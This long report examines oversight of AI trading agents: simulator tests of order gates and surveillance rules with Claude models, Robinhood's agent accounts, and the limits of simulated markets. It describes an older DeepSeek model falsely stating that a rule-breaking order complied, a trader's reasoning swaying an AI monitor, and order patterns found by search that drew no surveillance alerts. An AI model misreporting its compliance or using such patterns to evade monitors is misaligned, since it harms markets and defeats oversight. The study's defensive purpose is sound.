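One account at a time trades one asset in a limit order book. Code supplies the rest of the market, with 10 lots (units of trade) at each of three buy prices and three sell prices, plus small random orders. The program draws all its random numbers before trading starts, so it can run the same market again under a different control. With a scripted trader, any difference between the two runs comes from the control. A language model may also answer differently the second time, so the researchers had to compare many sessions.

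TradeGauntlet scores each control on detection, prevention and harm to legitimate traders. Detection is the share of sessions with at least one alert. Prevention is the share of the gain from moving the price that the control removes. Harm includes missed trades, worse prices and false alerts.

To measure how much a strategy gains from moving the price, the program runs it twice. In the first run, prices shift when the orders waiting on one side of the book outweigh those on the other. In the second, prices don't respond to this imbalance. A strategy that loses $16 in the first run and $20 in the second has gained $4 from moving the price.

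Most of the surveillance rules look for spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to execute them, to move the price for one's own benefit. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against a Nevada trader describes layering as spoofing with several such orders at different prices. The rules can check only orders and trades, so an alert is a reason to investigate but does not prove intent. One other rule flags any self-match.

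The simulator has two gates, which measure orders against depth, here the quantity that other traders offer at the best price. The per-order gate rejects:

- a limit order for more than twice the depth
- an order that would place the account's waiting orders at a third price on the same side
- an order that would cause a self-match

The aggregate gate makes the same checks and also caps the total size of the account's waiting orders on each side at twice the depth. Both gates can include a throttle, which blocks new orders from an account that has recently cancelled more than 90% of its orders.

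### Two Claude models as traders

Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 of the sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240, with extended reasoning switched off. Once a minute for 12 minutes, the model received the order book, its own waiting orders, its trades and the reason for any rejection, and replied with new orders. The 1,680 sessions cost $18.60 in total.

In half the sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply. Neither model triggered an alert on this task. Sonnet bought nearly all of the lots and Haiku bought about 60%. The aggregate gate lowered Haiku's figure by about 5 percentage points.

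In the other half, the model worked as a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the spread. The table shows the sessions without a gate and with the aggregate gate. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the lots bought and the lots sold, so a model that buys 25 and sells 20 scores 20.

| Model | Prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
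| Haiku | Task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku | With reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet | Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

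Every alert was a self-match, which a market maker can cause by forgetting an old order. If it still has an offer to sell at $100.05 and raises its bid to $100.05 as the market moves up, it may trade with itself. FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* generally counts unintentional self-matches as genuine trades, but it requires brokers to have procedures to prevent a pattern of them. Sonnet's ten sessions are therefore evidence of careless order handling, which a broker would have to correct, not of attempted manipulation.

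The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots per session, about 15%. Of the 89 orders it rejected, 63 would have put Sonnet's orders at too many prices, 16 would have caused a self-match, and 9 would have exceeded the cap on the total. An owner who worries only about self-matches could perhaps avoid much of the reduction by enforcing only that check. However, the study did not test that check alone, and a count of rejections does not show how many trades each check prevented. Dropping the limit on the number of prices would also make layering easier.

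### What a one-sentence reminder did

The reminder, a single sentence about proper conduct in the model's prompt, lowered Sonnet's alert rate by about 11 percentage points with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku had almost no self-matches to prevent, and the reminder reduced its fills by 2.8 lots per session, or about a fifth.

Haiku also gave more unreadable replies with the reminder. In market making, 45 of its 360 sessions with the reminder contained a reply the program could not read, compared with 4 of 360 without it. Nandi and colleagues left the incomplete sessions out of their comparisons, which could bias the estimated loss of fills in either direction. The unreadable replies are also a problem in themselves, because the simulator treats each one as a decision to do nothing.

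A reminder can therefore help one model and hinder another, even when both come from the same company. The study tested only one wording, and a different one might have worked better for Haiku. Even with Sonnet, self-matches still occurred in 2 of 30 sessions with the reminder, while the gate prevented all of them. An owner could reasonably use both the gate and the reminder after testing the reminder on the model that will trade.

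### Why zero alerts can be built in

Suppose the depth is 20 lots. A cap at twice the depth allows the account 40 waiting lots on one side, while a surveillance rule set at three times the depth raises an alert only at 60.

A per-order check with a limit of 40 lots rejects a single order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots each, which put the same 60 lots in the book. A 40-lot cap on the account's total accepts the first four of those orders and rejects the last two.

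With this cap in place, the alert can never fire:

1. Take any group of the account's orders waiting on one side, and consider the moment when the gate accepted the last of them. The gate accepted it only because the total, including the new order, was at most 40 lots.
2. After that moment, the group's total can only fall. Orders lose lots when they trade or when the account cancels them, and no order can grow.
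3. The total is therefore still at most 40 lots whenever the surveillance rule counts it. The rule needs at least 60, so it stays silent.

The same argument holds for any cap of *m* times the depth and any alert level of *k* times the depth, if *m* is less than *k*. It also holds when the depth changes, because the rule uses the largest depth recorded when the account submitted the orders in the group. A rule that used the current depth could still fire. For example, if the depth fell from 20 lots to 10 after the gate had accepted 40 lots, the alert level would fall to 30 lots.

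Nandi and colleagues checked this with a script that repeatedly placed six 10-lot orders in 40 simulated markets. The rule on the total raised an alert in all 40 markets both without a gate and with the per-order gate, but in none with the aggregate gate. Rules that checked only for single large orders, or for orders spread over several prices, missed the script every time.

If a firm reported zero alerts under the aggregate gate, that result would be an effect of the firm's own cap. It would not show whether the agent tried to place too many orders or whether the surveillance rule could recognize spoofing. Sonnet's alerts likewise dropped from ten to none because the gate rejects every order that would cause a self-match.

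It makes sense to keep running an alert rule that cannot fire while the gate works, because an alert would mean the gate has failed. This could happen if someone installed an update on only seven of eight servers, as at Knight Capital. The rule would preferably check the exchange's records instead of the gate's own.

### What agents try to do behind a gate

An agent's attempted orders are better evidence of its behaviour than the alerts. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the orders that newer models attempted in a simulated market where code enforces trading rules, such as a ban on trading after a 10% price move. On average, the code rejected 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. None of the rejected orders reached the market, so a count of executed violations would have been zero for all three models.

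GPT-6 Astra's low rejection rate is largely due to inactivity. It sent no orders in 42.5% of sessions, and the average counts those sessions as having no rejections. Without them, its rate rises to about 15%, above Claude Fable's 13%. The rate also depended on the assigned personality, with 14.6% of GPT-6 Astra's orders rejected when the prompt described an aggressive trader and 3.2% when it described a conservative one.

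Some of the rejections were hard for the models to avoid because the prompt left out details such as how many shares the agent had bought that day. Rejections remained common after Luo and colleagues supplied the missing details, at 7.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable. In one example, an older DeepSeek model wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, past the 10% limit, then tried to sell 900 shares and stated that the order complied with every rule.

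A second language model is not especially good at detecting market manipulation. Luo and colleagues gave four models 900 artificial trading records and asked whether each belonged to a manipulation pattern. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of alerts that are correct with the share of real cases found, ranged from 60.6% to 70.9%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 89.2% using the same information, although it had 900 labelled examples to learn from and the language models had none.

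The trader's explanation can also mislead the monitor. Claude Fable accepted 6% of rule-breaking orders when it judged them from only the rules and the account's state, and 15% when it also read the trader's reasons. An explicit instruction to check the order lowered the figure to 2%. The other three models showed no clear effect, but withholding the trader's reasons from the monitor is a simple precaution.

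### Searching for orders that draw no alert

Ordinary trading tasks don't test surveillance hard, because they give the agent no reason to evade it. Nandi and colleagues therefore wrote a program to search for order patterns that gained from moving the price without raising an alert. They ran it 24 times, with different gates and assumptions about how prices respond, and tried each resulting pattern in 100 new simulated markets. The surveillance rules raised no alert in any of the 2,400 sessions.

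In one setting without a gate, the search kept about 81% of the gain made by the six-order script, which had triggered an alert in every session. The patterns the search found still mostly lost money overall, because trading costs exceeded what they gained from moving the price.

The cap removed only part of the gain. Under three assumptions about prices, the best pattern found with a cap of twice the depth gained 37% to 44% less than the best found with no gate. Halving the cap raised the reduction to 59% to 67%. These figures are rough because repeated searches gave quite different results and the researchers picked the best scores after seeing them. When only orders close to the best price could move the market, the twice-depth cap removed at most 24% of the gain, and in one case none.

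These results depend on how strongly waiting orders move prices. Nandi and colleagues estimated the effect from five Nasdaq stocks on a single day, 21 June 2012. The data show that prices tend to rise after buy orders outweigh sell orders, but not that one trader's orders cause the rise, since the same news might cause both. A check in ABIDES, another market simulator, suggested that very large displays of orders move prices less than the estimate implies. If so, the gains and the share that the cap removes are probably overestimated.

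The search did worse on recorded prices than on simulated ones. When the researchers replayed some of the patterns, with no gate, on 30 short stretches of real prices from the same day, the rules raised alerts in 16 to 23 of the 30, depending on the setting. A new search on real prices cut this to three or four, but in one setting that meant losing about 70% of the gain. Surveillance may therefore make manipulation less rewarding even when it fails to stop a determined manipulator.

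Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to do the searching. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one prompt, and the search program that succeeded used no language model, so this kind of refusal would not have stopped it.

### The price of a more sensitive detector

The written rules might have been weak, so the researchers tried two other methods. One compared the number of orders and cancellations with the number of trades. The other was a logistic regression trained to separate legitimate sessions from random examples of the kind of pattern the search could produce. The table shows how many sessions each method flagged.

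| Method | Patterns found by the search | Large market maker | Other legitimate traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Orders compared with trades | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The learned detector caught every pattern, but the test was easy because the detector had trained on examples from the same family. It might miss other kinds of manipulation. It also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker, whose job requires replacing its offers often.

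A false-alert rate of 15% is high when manipulation is rare. Suppose a broker monitors 1,000 sessions by large market makers, ten of which involve manipulation. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 15% of the rest produces about 150 false alerts. The broker could investigate 160 cases to find ten, but it could hardly freeze every flagged account automatically. The learned detector is therefore better suited to choosing sessions for a person to review than to acting as a gate, which needs rules that are almost never wrong.

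### What the gates cost ordinary traders

The researchers measured how much the gates hindered scripted traders with legitimate tasks. With the cap at twice the depth, two scripts that slowly bought or sold a large order and a small market maker lost almost nothing. A large market maker lost about 9% of its volume when the throttle was on and none when only the cap applied. A more patient market maker, which left its orders in the book longer, lost 31% of its volume to the cap. But its profit did not change detectably and it held smaller positions on average, so lost volume alone would have wrongly made this look like the worst damage in the test.

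A stricter cap, equal to the depth, almost completely shut out both of the bigger market makers. One of the slow scripts also filled about 20 percentage points less of its order. These are serious drawbacks, and the cap still left part of the manipulative gain in place.

Short tests can also understate how much the checks reduce trading. With the aggregate gate and its throttle, the large market maker lost 14% of its volume in a 12-minute session but 75% in an hour. The throttle reacts to cancellations over the previous half hour, so it blocked the trader repeatedly in the longer session. Sonnet's 15% loss also comes from 12-minute sessions, in which the throttle can have caused at most one of Sonnet's 89 rejections. The loss could be much larger over a full trading day.

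Prevention has another drawback, because legitimate traders also benefit when their waiting orders move the price. In one setting, the patient market maker gained more from this than any pattern the search found. Such a gain therefore doesn't prove manipulation, and a cap that removes it also takes money from honest traders.

### Counting across a whole team

TradeGauntlet tests one account, so its results apply to an AI trading team only by inference. Setting a separate limit for each agent fails for waiting orders, as it did for holdings in chip makers, because the orders add up across the team. For example, with a depth of 20 lots and a cap of 40 lots per agent, four agents could each place 15 lots on the same side and stay under their caps, but their combined 60 lots would be enough to trigger an alert.

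A surveillance rule that also counted each agent separately would never fire, since no agent could get past 40 lots. The owner would see four clean records and could take them as evidence that the team was under control. A rule that added up the whole team's orders could fire, so a lack of alerts would be some evidence of control. The total must therefore cover all of one owner's agents and accounts, both at the gate and in surveillance.

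The same applies to self-matches, because a gate that checks only one agent's orders cannot detect that they would trade with another's. FINRA requires brokers to prevent patterns of self-matches between related algorithms, and it presumes that algorithms within the smallest unit of a firm's internal controls are related. The agents of one team would probably fall within one such unit.

Adding up by owner has precedents. CME Group's *Position Limits* combines the positions in all futures accounts that a person controls or owns at least 10% of, although it doesn't cover waiting orders. Spoofing cases show why the number of accounts matters. The SEC alleged that the Nevada trader spread his orders over several brokers so that none of them could see everything he did. In another case, the SEC (2026) alleged that a California trader used accounts at two brokers.

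An honest owner could count orders across all the brokers by placing a single order gate in front of them. If the owner is dishonest, only someone with data from several brokers, such as an exchange or a regulator, can add up the orders.

A correct total would still miss some joint behaviour. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a check that reviewed one request at a time in a simulated exchange with ten agents. The check withheld only 17.5% of the requests it had labelled as suspect, and it could not stop schemes that several agents carried out together. Measures of how closely agents' positions move together exist, but Ren and colleagues found no study that applies them to agents trading in a live market.

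A shared cap also leaves each agent less room to trade. If four market-making agents divide 40 lots equally, each can have 10 lots waiting on one side, which is half the depth. The large market makers in TradeGauntlet could hardly trade even with a cap equal to the full depth. A team may therefore do better to let one agent place all the market-making orders while the others only advise it.

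## Robinhood's separate accounts for AI agents

Few private investors could write and run order gates like the ones in TradeGauntlet. Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, offers them a simpler limit. The customer opens a separate account, puts money into it and lets an AI agent trade with only that money.

### How the product has changed since May 2026

Robinhood launched the accounts on 27 May 2026 for customers who already had an agent. Customers connected it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a language model use outside services, so that Claude or ChatGPT, for example, could place orders. Robinhood (2026) promised to notify customers of every trade, show a live record of the agent's activity and provide a button to disconnect the agent at any time.

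In June, agents could only buy shares and sell shares they already held, according to Robinhood's support page *Trading with your agent*. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Robinhood added options shortly after the launch, and Finder's guide to the product also lists cryptocurrency.

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents that customers can set up inside its app, without any outside software. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the customer chose among two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, then gave instructions in plain English.

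| Feature | May and June 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The customer's own | The customer's own or one in the app |
| Assets | Shares, with no short selling | Options and cryptocurrency as well |
| Approval | The agent previews trades "when appropriate" | The customer approves each trade, unless they turn this off |
| Money | A separate account | A separate account |
| Who bears the losses | The customer | The customer |

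Other brokers have similar products. According to Finder, the broker Public introduced its first agents on 31 March, and Coinbase introduced its tool for cryptocurrency on 11 June.

### 150,000 customers and 30 million uses a day

According to the September announcement, more than 150,000 customers had agent accounts. That is about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers. These customers had opened their accounts since May, when using one still required connecting an outside agent, so the figure is a poor measure of demand for the simpler version.

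Robinhood also announced that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Most of these uses are probably not trades, though Roberts reported the figure as the number of transactions. Of the ten tools on the June support page, one places orders, one cancels them, and the other eight look up information or simulate an order. Thirty million uses a day is about 200 per account, which an agent could reach by checking one price every two minutes while the stock market is open.

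On 27 October, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that the agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That averages about $1,700 per customer for 150,000 customers, or less if the number of customers had grown since September. The total is less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform. Most customers seem to be experimenting with small amounts, although a few accounts may be very large.

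### When an agent can lose more than the deposit

If a customer deposits $2,000 and the agent can only buy shares with that cash, the customer can lose at most $2,000, however badly the model behaves. The same cap applies to a team of agents trading through one such account, because they share one limit on total spending. The separate account does not by itself stop the agents from all buying shares in chip makers.

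Borrowing removes this cap. Suppose the agent borrows another $2,000 and buys $4,000 of shares, which then fall by 60% to $1,600. After the shares are sold, the customer still owes $400 and has lost $2,400 in total. A broker would normally sell the shares before the loss got that large, but it may not be able to if the price drops suddenly.

Robinhood's agent accounts may allow borrowing. The *AI Agent Agreement*, which set the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent, allowed margin accounts, in which the broker lends money against the customer's holdings. It warned that such an account could lose more than the initial investment. The terms for customers may differ, so anyone who treats the deposit as their maximum loss should first check that the account cannot borrow.

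Options need a similar check. A customer who only buys options can lose no more than the price paid, but selling an option without protection can cost far more, as in Wang and Saxena's example. Robinhood warns on its product page that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. This does not show that agents may use those strategies, because the June support page had almost the same warning when agents could trade only shares.

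An agent can still lose money quickly even if the cap on the total loss is reliable. The employee terms let an agent run a task as often as once a minute. If it alternately bought and sold $2,000 of shares every minute of a 390-minute trading day, it would make 195 round trips. With a spread of 0.05%, each would cost about $1, so the customer would lose nearly a tenth of the deposit in a day even if the share price didn't fall. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time, according to Roberts, but that would not prevent this loss unless the number of trades was also limited. The customer can also undo the cap by depositing more after a loss.

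The separate account limits where an outside agent can trade, but the agent can still read the balances, positions, transactions and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. This access helps an agent avoid buying more of what the customer already owns. But it gives the agent far more information than a simple order requires, and an attacker could plant instructions to try to make the agent pass that information on. Robinhood notes that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment. The separate account does little to protect customers from such leaks.

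### Disconnecting an agent leaves its orders in place

A notification arrives after the trade, so it can only help the customer prevent the next one. The customer can then disconnect the agent, but this is weaker than the kill switch that EU rules require of trading firms. Under the employee terms, pausing or disabling the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received, which the customer has to deal with separately.

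Disconnecting an agent also leaves its holdings in the account. If the agent was watching the price and planned to sell after a 5% fall, it can no longer make that sale. A stop-loss order already placed with the broker would still work, so it makes sense to require one for each purchase, as STEWARD does.

Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", so a customer who is asleep or at work may press the disconnect button too late. A loss halt in Robinhood's own code would not depend on the customer noticing the problem.

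### What approving each trade can and cannot do

At launch, the customer's instructions largely determined whether the agent asked before trading. Robinhood's support pages warned that an agent told to act without approval could trade without confirmation. The optional manual approvals applied to credit card purchases, which were part of a separate product launched the same day.

The account now has a trade approval setting, which Robinhood turns on by default. If Robinhood's servers enforce the setting, this is an improvement, because an agent that misreads its instructions still can't skip approval. It is also better than tastytrade's trial run, which leaves the approval to the agent. The setting may not have reached every customer, since Finder describes trade approvals as still rolling out.

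Approval works best against errors that are obvious from the order. A customer who asked for $200 of Ford shares can easily reject an order for $2,000. But an order can look harmless and still leave the account with a risky portfolio. Ten $200 purchases, each in a different chip maker, would put a whole $2,000 deposit into one industry. An approval screen should therefore show both the order and what the account will hold after the trade.

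How the agent explains the trade may also affect the customer's judgement, as it affected the judgement of one of the language models that Luo and colleagues tested as monitors. People may react differently from models, but it would be sensible to show the customer the order and its effect on the account before the agent's argument for the trade.

At Robinhood, the customer is responsible for the agent's trades whether or not they approved them. The case for requiring approval therefore depends on the mistakes it catches, not on the common argument that it keeps a person responsible.

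The main argument against approval is that it takes time. If an agent proposed a trade every minute and the customer spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing them would take more than three hours per trading day. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which repeats an instruction around the clock and can "look for opportunities while you sleep". With approvals on, a trade proposed at three in the morning has to wait until the customer wakes up, and the price may have changed by then. The customers most interested in Loops therefore have the strongest reason to turn approvals off.

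Waiting for approval can also increase losses. An agent that wants to sell during a sharp fall needs the same approval as one that wants to buy, even though selling reduces the amount at risk in an account that holds only shares bought with cash. It would make sense to require approval for purchases but not sales, much as STEWARD allows only sales in the afternoon. This would not work for options, because selling an option can create a new risk.

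Customers may also stop reading requests after approving a hundred reasonable ones, and the setting would then add a delay but no protection. Robinhood could look for signs of this in how many requests customers reject, how long they look at each one and how many customers turn the setting off. A low rejection rate alone would not show inattention, because customers would also reject few requests from a good agent. A better test would be to add some deliberately wrong requests, which Robinhood would never execute, and count how many of them customers rejected.

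Until such evidence exists, it is probably safest to require approval only for unusual trades. Code could reject orders that break a fixed limit, let small and ordinary ones through, and send the rest to the customer for approval. Customers who received fewer requests would have more reason to read each one. Robinhood would also have a commercial reason to like this arrangement, because long delays and unanswered requests cost it money. The Information reports that customers' trading brought in most of Robinhood's revenue in the first quarter.

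### Robinhood's role in the agent's decisions

Robinhood tells customers that they assume all risk for orders placed by their agents. It also says in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. This plausibly describes the product as it launched in May, when customers connected an agent they had chosen from another company.

Robinhood's product page uses the same wording for the in-app agents, but the description fits them less well. According to the employee terms, another company supplies the language model, while Robinhood provides the tools, the interface and the connection to the account. Robinhood also decides which models to offer. It could still argue that it doesn't choose the trades, but it has much more influence over how the agent works than it had in May.

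Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it compares relying on one to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak when approvals are off, because the agent can then place orders itself, whereas the customer would have to act on a friend's suggestion.

The employee terms also made testers responsible for any market manipulation by the agent, whether or not they intended it. This could matter to ordinary users, since few would know to look for self-matches like Claude Sonnet's in TradeGauntlet. A broker could block these automatically, at least within one account.

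### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to Paul Atkins, the chairman of the SEC, about brokers that let AI agents trade for private investors. The letter, by Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues, does not name Robinhood, but it repeats the wording of Robinhood's disclosures. Its 13 questions ask:

- whether the SEC consulted the brokers and AI companies, and whether it gave any of them formal approval or guidance (questions 1 and 2)
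- which safeguards it requires or recommends, such as limits on funding, positions and order size, approval of trades, and transaction logs (3 and 5)
- whether AI developers are liable for their agents' trades, when they must register as brokers or advisers, whether they must act in the customer's best interest, and which rules cover their use of customer data (4, 7, 8 and 10)
- whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's own duties (6)
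- whether the SEC has analysed the ability of particular models to comply with securities law (9)
- whether it has assessed the risk that agents trade alike and destabilize markets, or act on false, outdated or planted information (11 and 12)
- whether its legal powers are sufficient or Congress needs to act (13)

Question 6 matters most for Robinhood's disclosures. If a broker's duties stay the same whatever agent the customer connects, Robinhood could not avoid them by calling the agent a third party's product. An answer to question 5 could make controls that Robinhood now offers voluntarily, such as the separate account, a minimum requirement for every broker.

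The safeguards listed in question 5 mostly apply to one customer at a time, so they would not address the herding raised in question 11. Agents may be more likely to trade alike when customers choose from the same short list of models. The accounts hold about $250 million, so if all the agents sold at once, they would hardly move a large company's share price. The effect could matter for a small company, or if the accounts grew a great deal.

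Foster and Sherman asked for written answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply as of 13 August.

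## Simulated and paper markets as controlled environments

Robinhood's separate accounts limit what a team can lose, but the team still makes its early mistakes with real money. An owner can find many faults sooner in a simulated or paper market, where a bad order loses no money. Each of these environments leaves out part of a real market, so faults that depend on that part won't show up in it.

| Environment | What is real | What is missing | Failures it can reveal |
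|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past prices | Past prices and news | Price impact, rivals' reactions, news the model has never seen | Wrong arithmetic, orders that break a limit |
| Simulated order book | The way an exchange matches orders | Real news, and rivals who do more than their programs allow | Price impact, self-matches, too many waiting orders |
| Market of AI agents | The models' reactions to one another | Real news, human traders | Herding, collusion |
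| Paper account | Current prices and news | Price impact, rivals' reactions, real fills | Slow decisions, faulty data, missing stops |
| Live account with a small sum | Everything, at a small size | The impact of large orders | Poor fills, unexpected costs, faults at the broker |

### Prices that do not react

In a replay, code feeds the team old prices and news one day at a time and calculates what the team's trades would have earned. Those trades don't change the recorded prices, so even heavy selling can't make a replayed crash worse.

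Tests that match news to prices by calendar date can also give an agent information from the future, as *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) warns. If a company reports at 4:30 p.m. and the replay attaches the report to that day's 4 p.m. closing price, the agent trades at that price on news released half an hour later.

A simulated order book replaces the recorded prices with a matching program and artificial traders, so each order changes the price of the next. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes a simulator in which tens of thousands of trading agents send messages to one exchange agent. The messages are modeled on Nasdaq's, and the user can set the delay between each trader and the exchange. An owner could use that delay to see what happens to the orders of a team that needs four minutes to decide. Byrd and colleagues used the simulator to study market impact,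 which suits a simulator well because it can run the same day with and without a given order.

Results from a simulated market depend on how its artificial traders behave. TradeGauntlet and ABIDES give similar results for small displays of waiting orders but different results for large ones. When Nandi and colleagues placed their largest display in ABIDES, the price moved by only about 4.5% of the spread within a second, while their formula for Microsoft shares predicted 12%. An owner who tested a cap on waiting orders in just one of these markets could badly misjudge how much the cap achieves.

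### Why a language model may know the past it trades

A language model's training text, which ends at its knowledge cutoff, includes old share prices and articles explaining why they rose or fell. When a simulation replays a period before the cutoff, the model may have learned the outcome in training, even if its prompt contains only news from the time. Auditing the test data won't reveal this leak, because it is in the model itself.

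Telling a language model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't stop it from using what it knows about later events. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, then asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in given quarters. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters between then and its real cutoff in October 2023. For quarters after the real cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time. Hiding company names didn't work either, as GPT-4o identified the company in every anonymized earnings call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

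Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that no result from before the cutoff can show whether a model is forecasting or remembering. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may come from a model that remembers the answer but withholds it to follow the instruction.

A model's memory of past markets can greatly inflate its simulated returns. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five agent designs on GPT-4o in two periods when the market gained about 13%, one in 2021 and one in 2024. Returns were between 50% (for TradingAgents) and 72% lower in the later period, which the model could not have remembered. The similar market gains make the comparison fairer, but 2024 may still have been a harder year for these strategies.

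In the same study, Li, Zeng and colleagues changed prices, news and other inputs to see whether the agents would change their predictions. TradingAgents kept 69% of its predictions and another design kept 82%. The researchers read this as evidence of memory, though an agent that almost always answers "buy" would also keep most of its predictions.

Memory seems to matter less when a model only judges the tone of news. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models trained only on text up to a set date. Portfolios that followed these models' sentiment ratings earned 28.3 basis points on average, compared with 33.0 for portfolios that used versions also trained on later text, so hindsight accounted for about a seventh of the higher figure. Ren and colleagues likewise describe the bias in news-based forecasts as modest.

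Testing only on dates after the cutoff avoids the problem but leaves little data. A model whose training text ended six months ago has about 125 trading days of unseen prices, perhaps without a single crash. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to make older data usable by subtracting the model's memory from its answer. They run the model once with the financial data and once with a prompt that asks it to recall the outcome, then combine the scores it gives each possible next word:

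adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the data give "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, which makes the chance of "buy" 73% if those are the only options. Memory alone gives scores of 3 and 0. With α at 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the preference for buying disappears. The method raises α when the model is unusually confident about a company on a particular date.

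Across eleven models, this raised the correlation between the ranking on old data and the ranking in 2025 from 0.78 to 0.85. The improvement is useful but doesn't show that the memory is gone. The method also requires the model's raw scores, which many commercial providers don't fully disclose.

The main danger in a safety test is that it never triggers the limits. In a replay of early 2020, a team that remembers the March crash may sell in February and never reach its loss halt. The owner would see a small drawdown but wouldn't learn whether the halt works.

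### Paper money and real money in the same weeks

A paper account avoids the memory problem because a model can't have learned tomorrow's prices in training. This is one strength of STEWARD's 102-day run. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the memory problem can matter. ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked as good as those from standard methods on past periods, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date.

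Paper accounts still use simulated fills. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same cryptocurrency trading methods in replay, on paper and with real money over the same four weeks. Only four methods reached the live stage, and three of them did worse with real money than on paper. One of the four, based on the language model Qwen, gained 10.1% on paper and 3.7% live, while bitcoin gained 11.6%.

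The average gap between the price a method intended and the price it got was about six times as large in live trading as in paper trading, at 0.19%. (The paper's text gives 1.86%, but its table lists the figure in thousandths.) One method's maximum drawdown rose from 19.1% in paper trading to 21.5% in live trading, so it would have exceeded a 20% limit that it had met in paper trading.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on hundreds of agents that mostly traded on their own company's paper system. The system filled every order at the current price, regardless of size. It also closed failing positions bought with borrowed money roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have, so an owner who counted these forced closures would have underestimated the danger.

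The system exposed a fault that a replay could easily have missed. Over 48 hours, an error in a usage quota left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. The agents had made their decisions, but the software did not fully carry them out.

Live trading with small sums can also show how separately owned agents behave together, which a paper test of one team cannot. In an earlier contest on the company's other platform, 3,454 active agents traded with real money using the same language model, and 1,544 of them bought the same token within one hour.

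### What seals an agent economy

A market made up of AI agents can be a laboratory or part of the ordinary economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge unplanned unless people deliberately build something else. Robinhood's agents are already close to being in such an economy, since they trade alongside everyone else.

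Operators can better separate a sandbox from the real economy by giving agents their own currency and restricting its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose a sandbox lets each agent convert at most $50,000 of tokens a day. If a faulty agent wins $1 million in tokens from the others, it can take out only 5% on the first day, which gives the operator time to freeze its account. This slows the spread of the loss beyond the sandbox, but the other agents' owners still lose whatever they paid for those tokens.

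No single owner controls how sealed the whole economy is. A broker might keep its agents in a closed market while its rivals connect theirs to the stock exchange. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat permeability as a collective action problem, and they think the economy may only ever be partly sealed.

One proposal has three levels of oversight. Automated overseers enforce simple rules and look for signs of fraud or wider danger. A second automated system can freeze an account or a trade while it gathers evidence, and people decide the novel or high-stakes cases. All three levels rely on a record of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.

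*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, adds more specific controls:

- Data enter the sandbox only through approved gateways, and people check financial transactions before they take effect outside.
- Every agent has a cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner.
- An agent puts down a deposit before a high-stakes task and loses it if an independent overseer finds malicious or negligent conduct.
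- Circuit breakers can slow down or charge fast-moving agents, and can pause the whole market if necessary.

The identity requirement would let the market add up the orders from all of an owner's agents without relying on the owner to do so.

Neither paper tests these safeguards, and their combined strength depends on whether they miss the same trades. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of harmful trades. One harmful trade in a thousand passes all three if the misses are independent, but one in ten does if the checks all use the same language model and miss the same trades. An owner should therefore want at least one check that doesn't use a language model.

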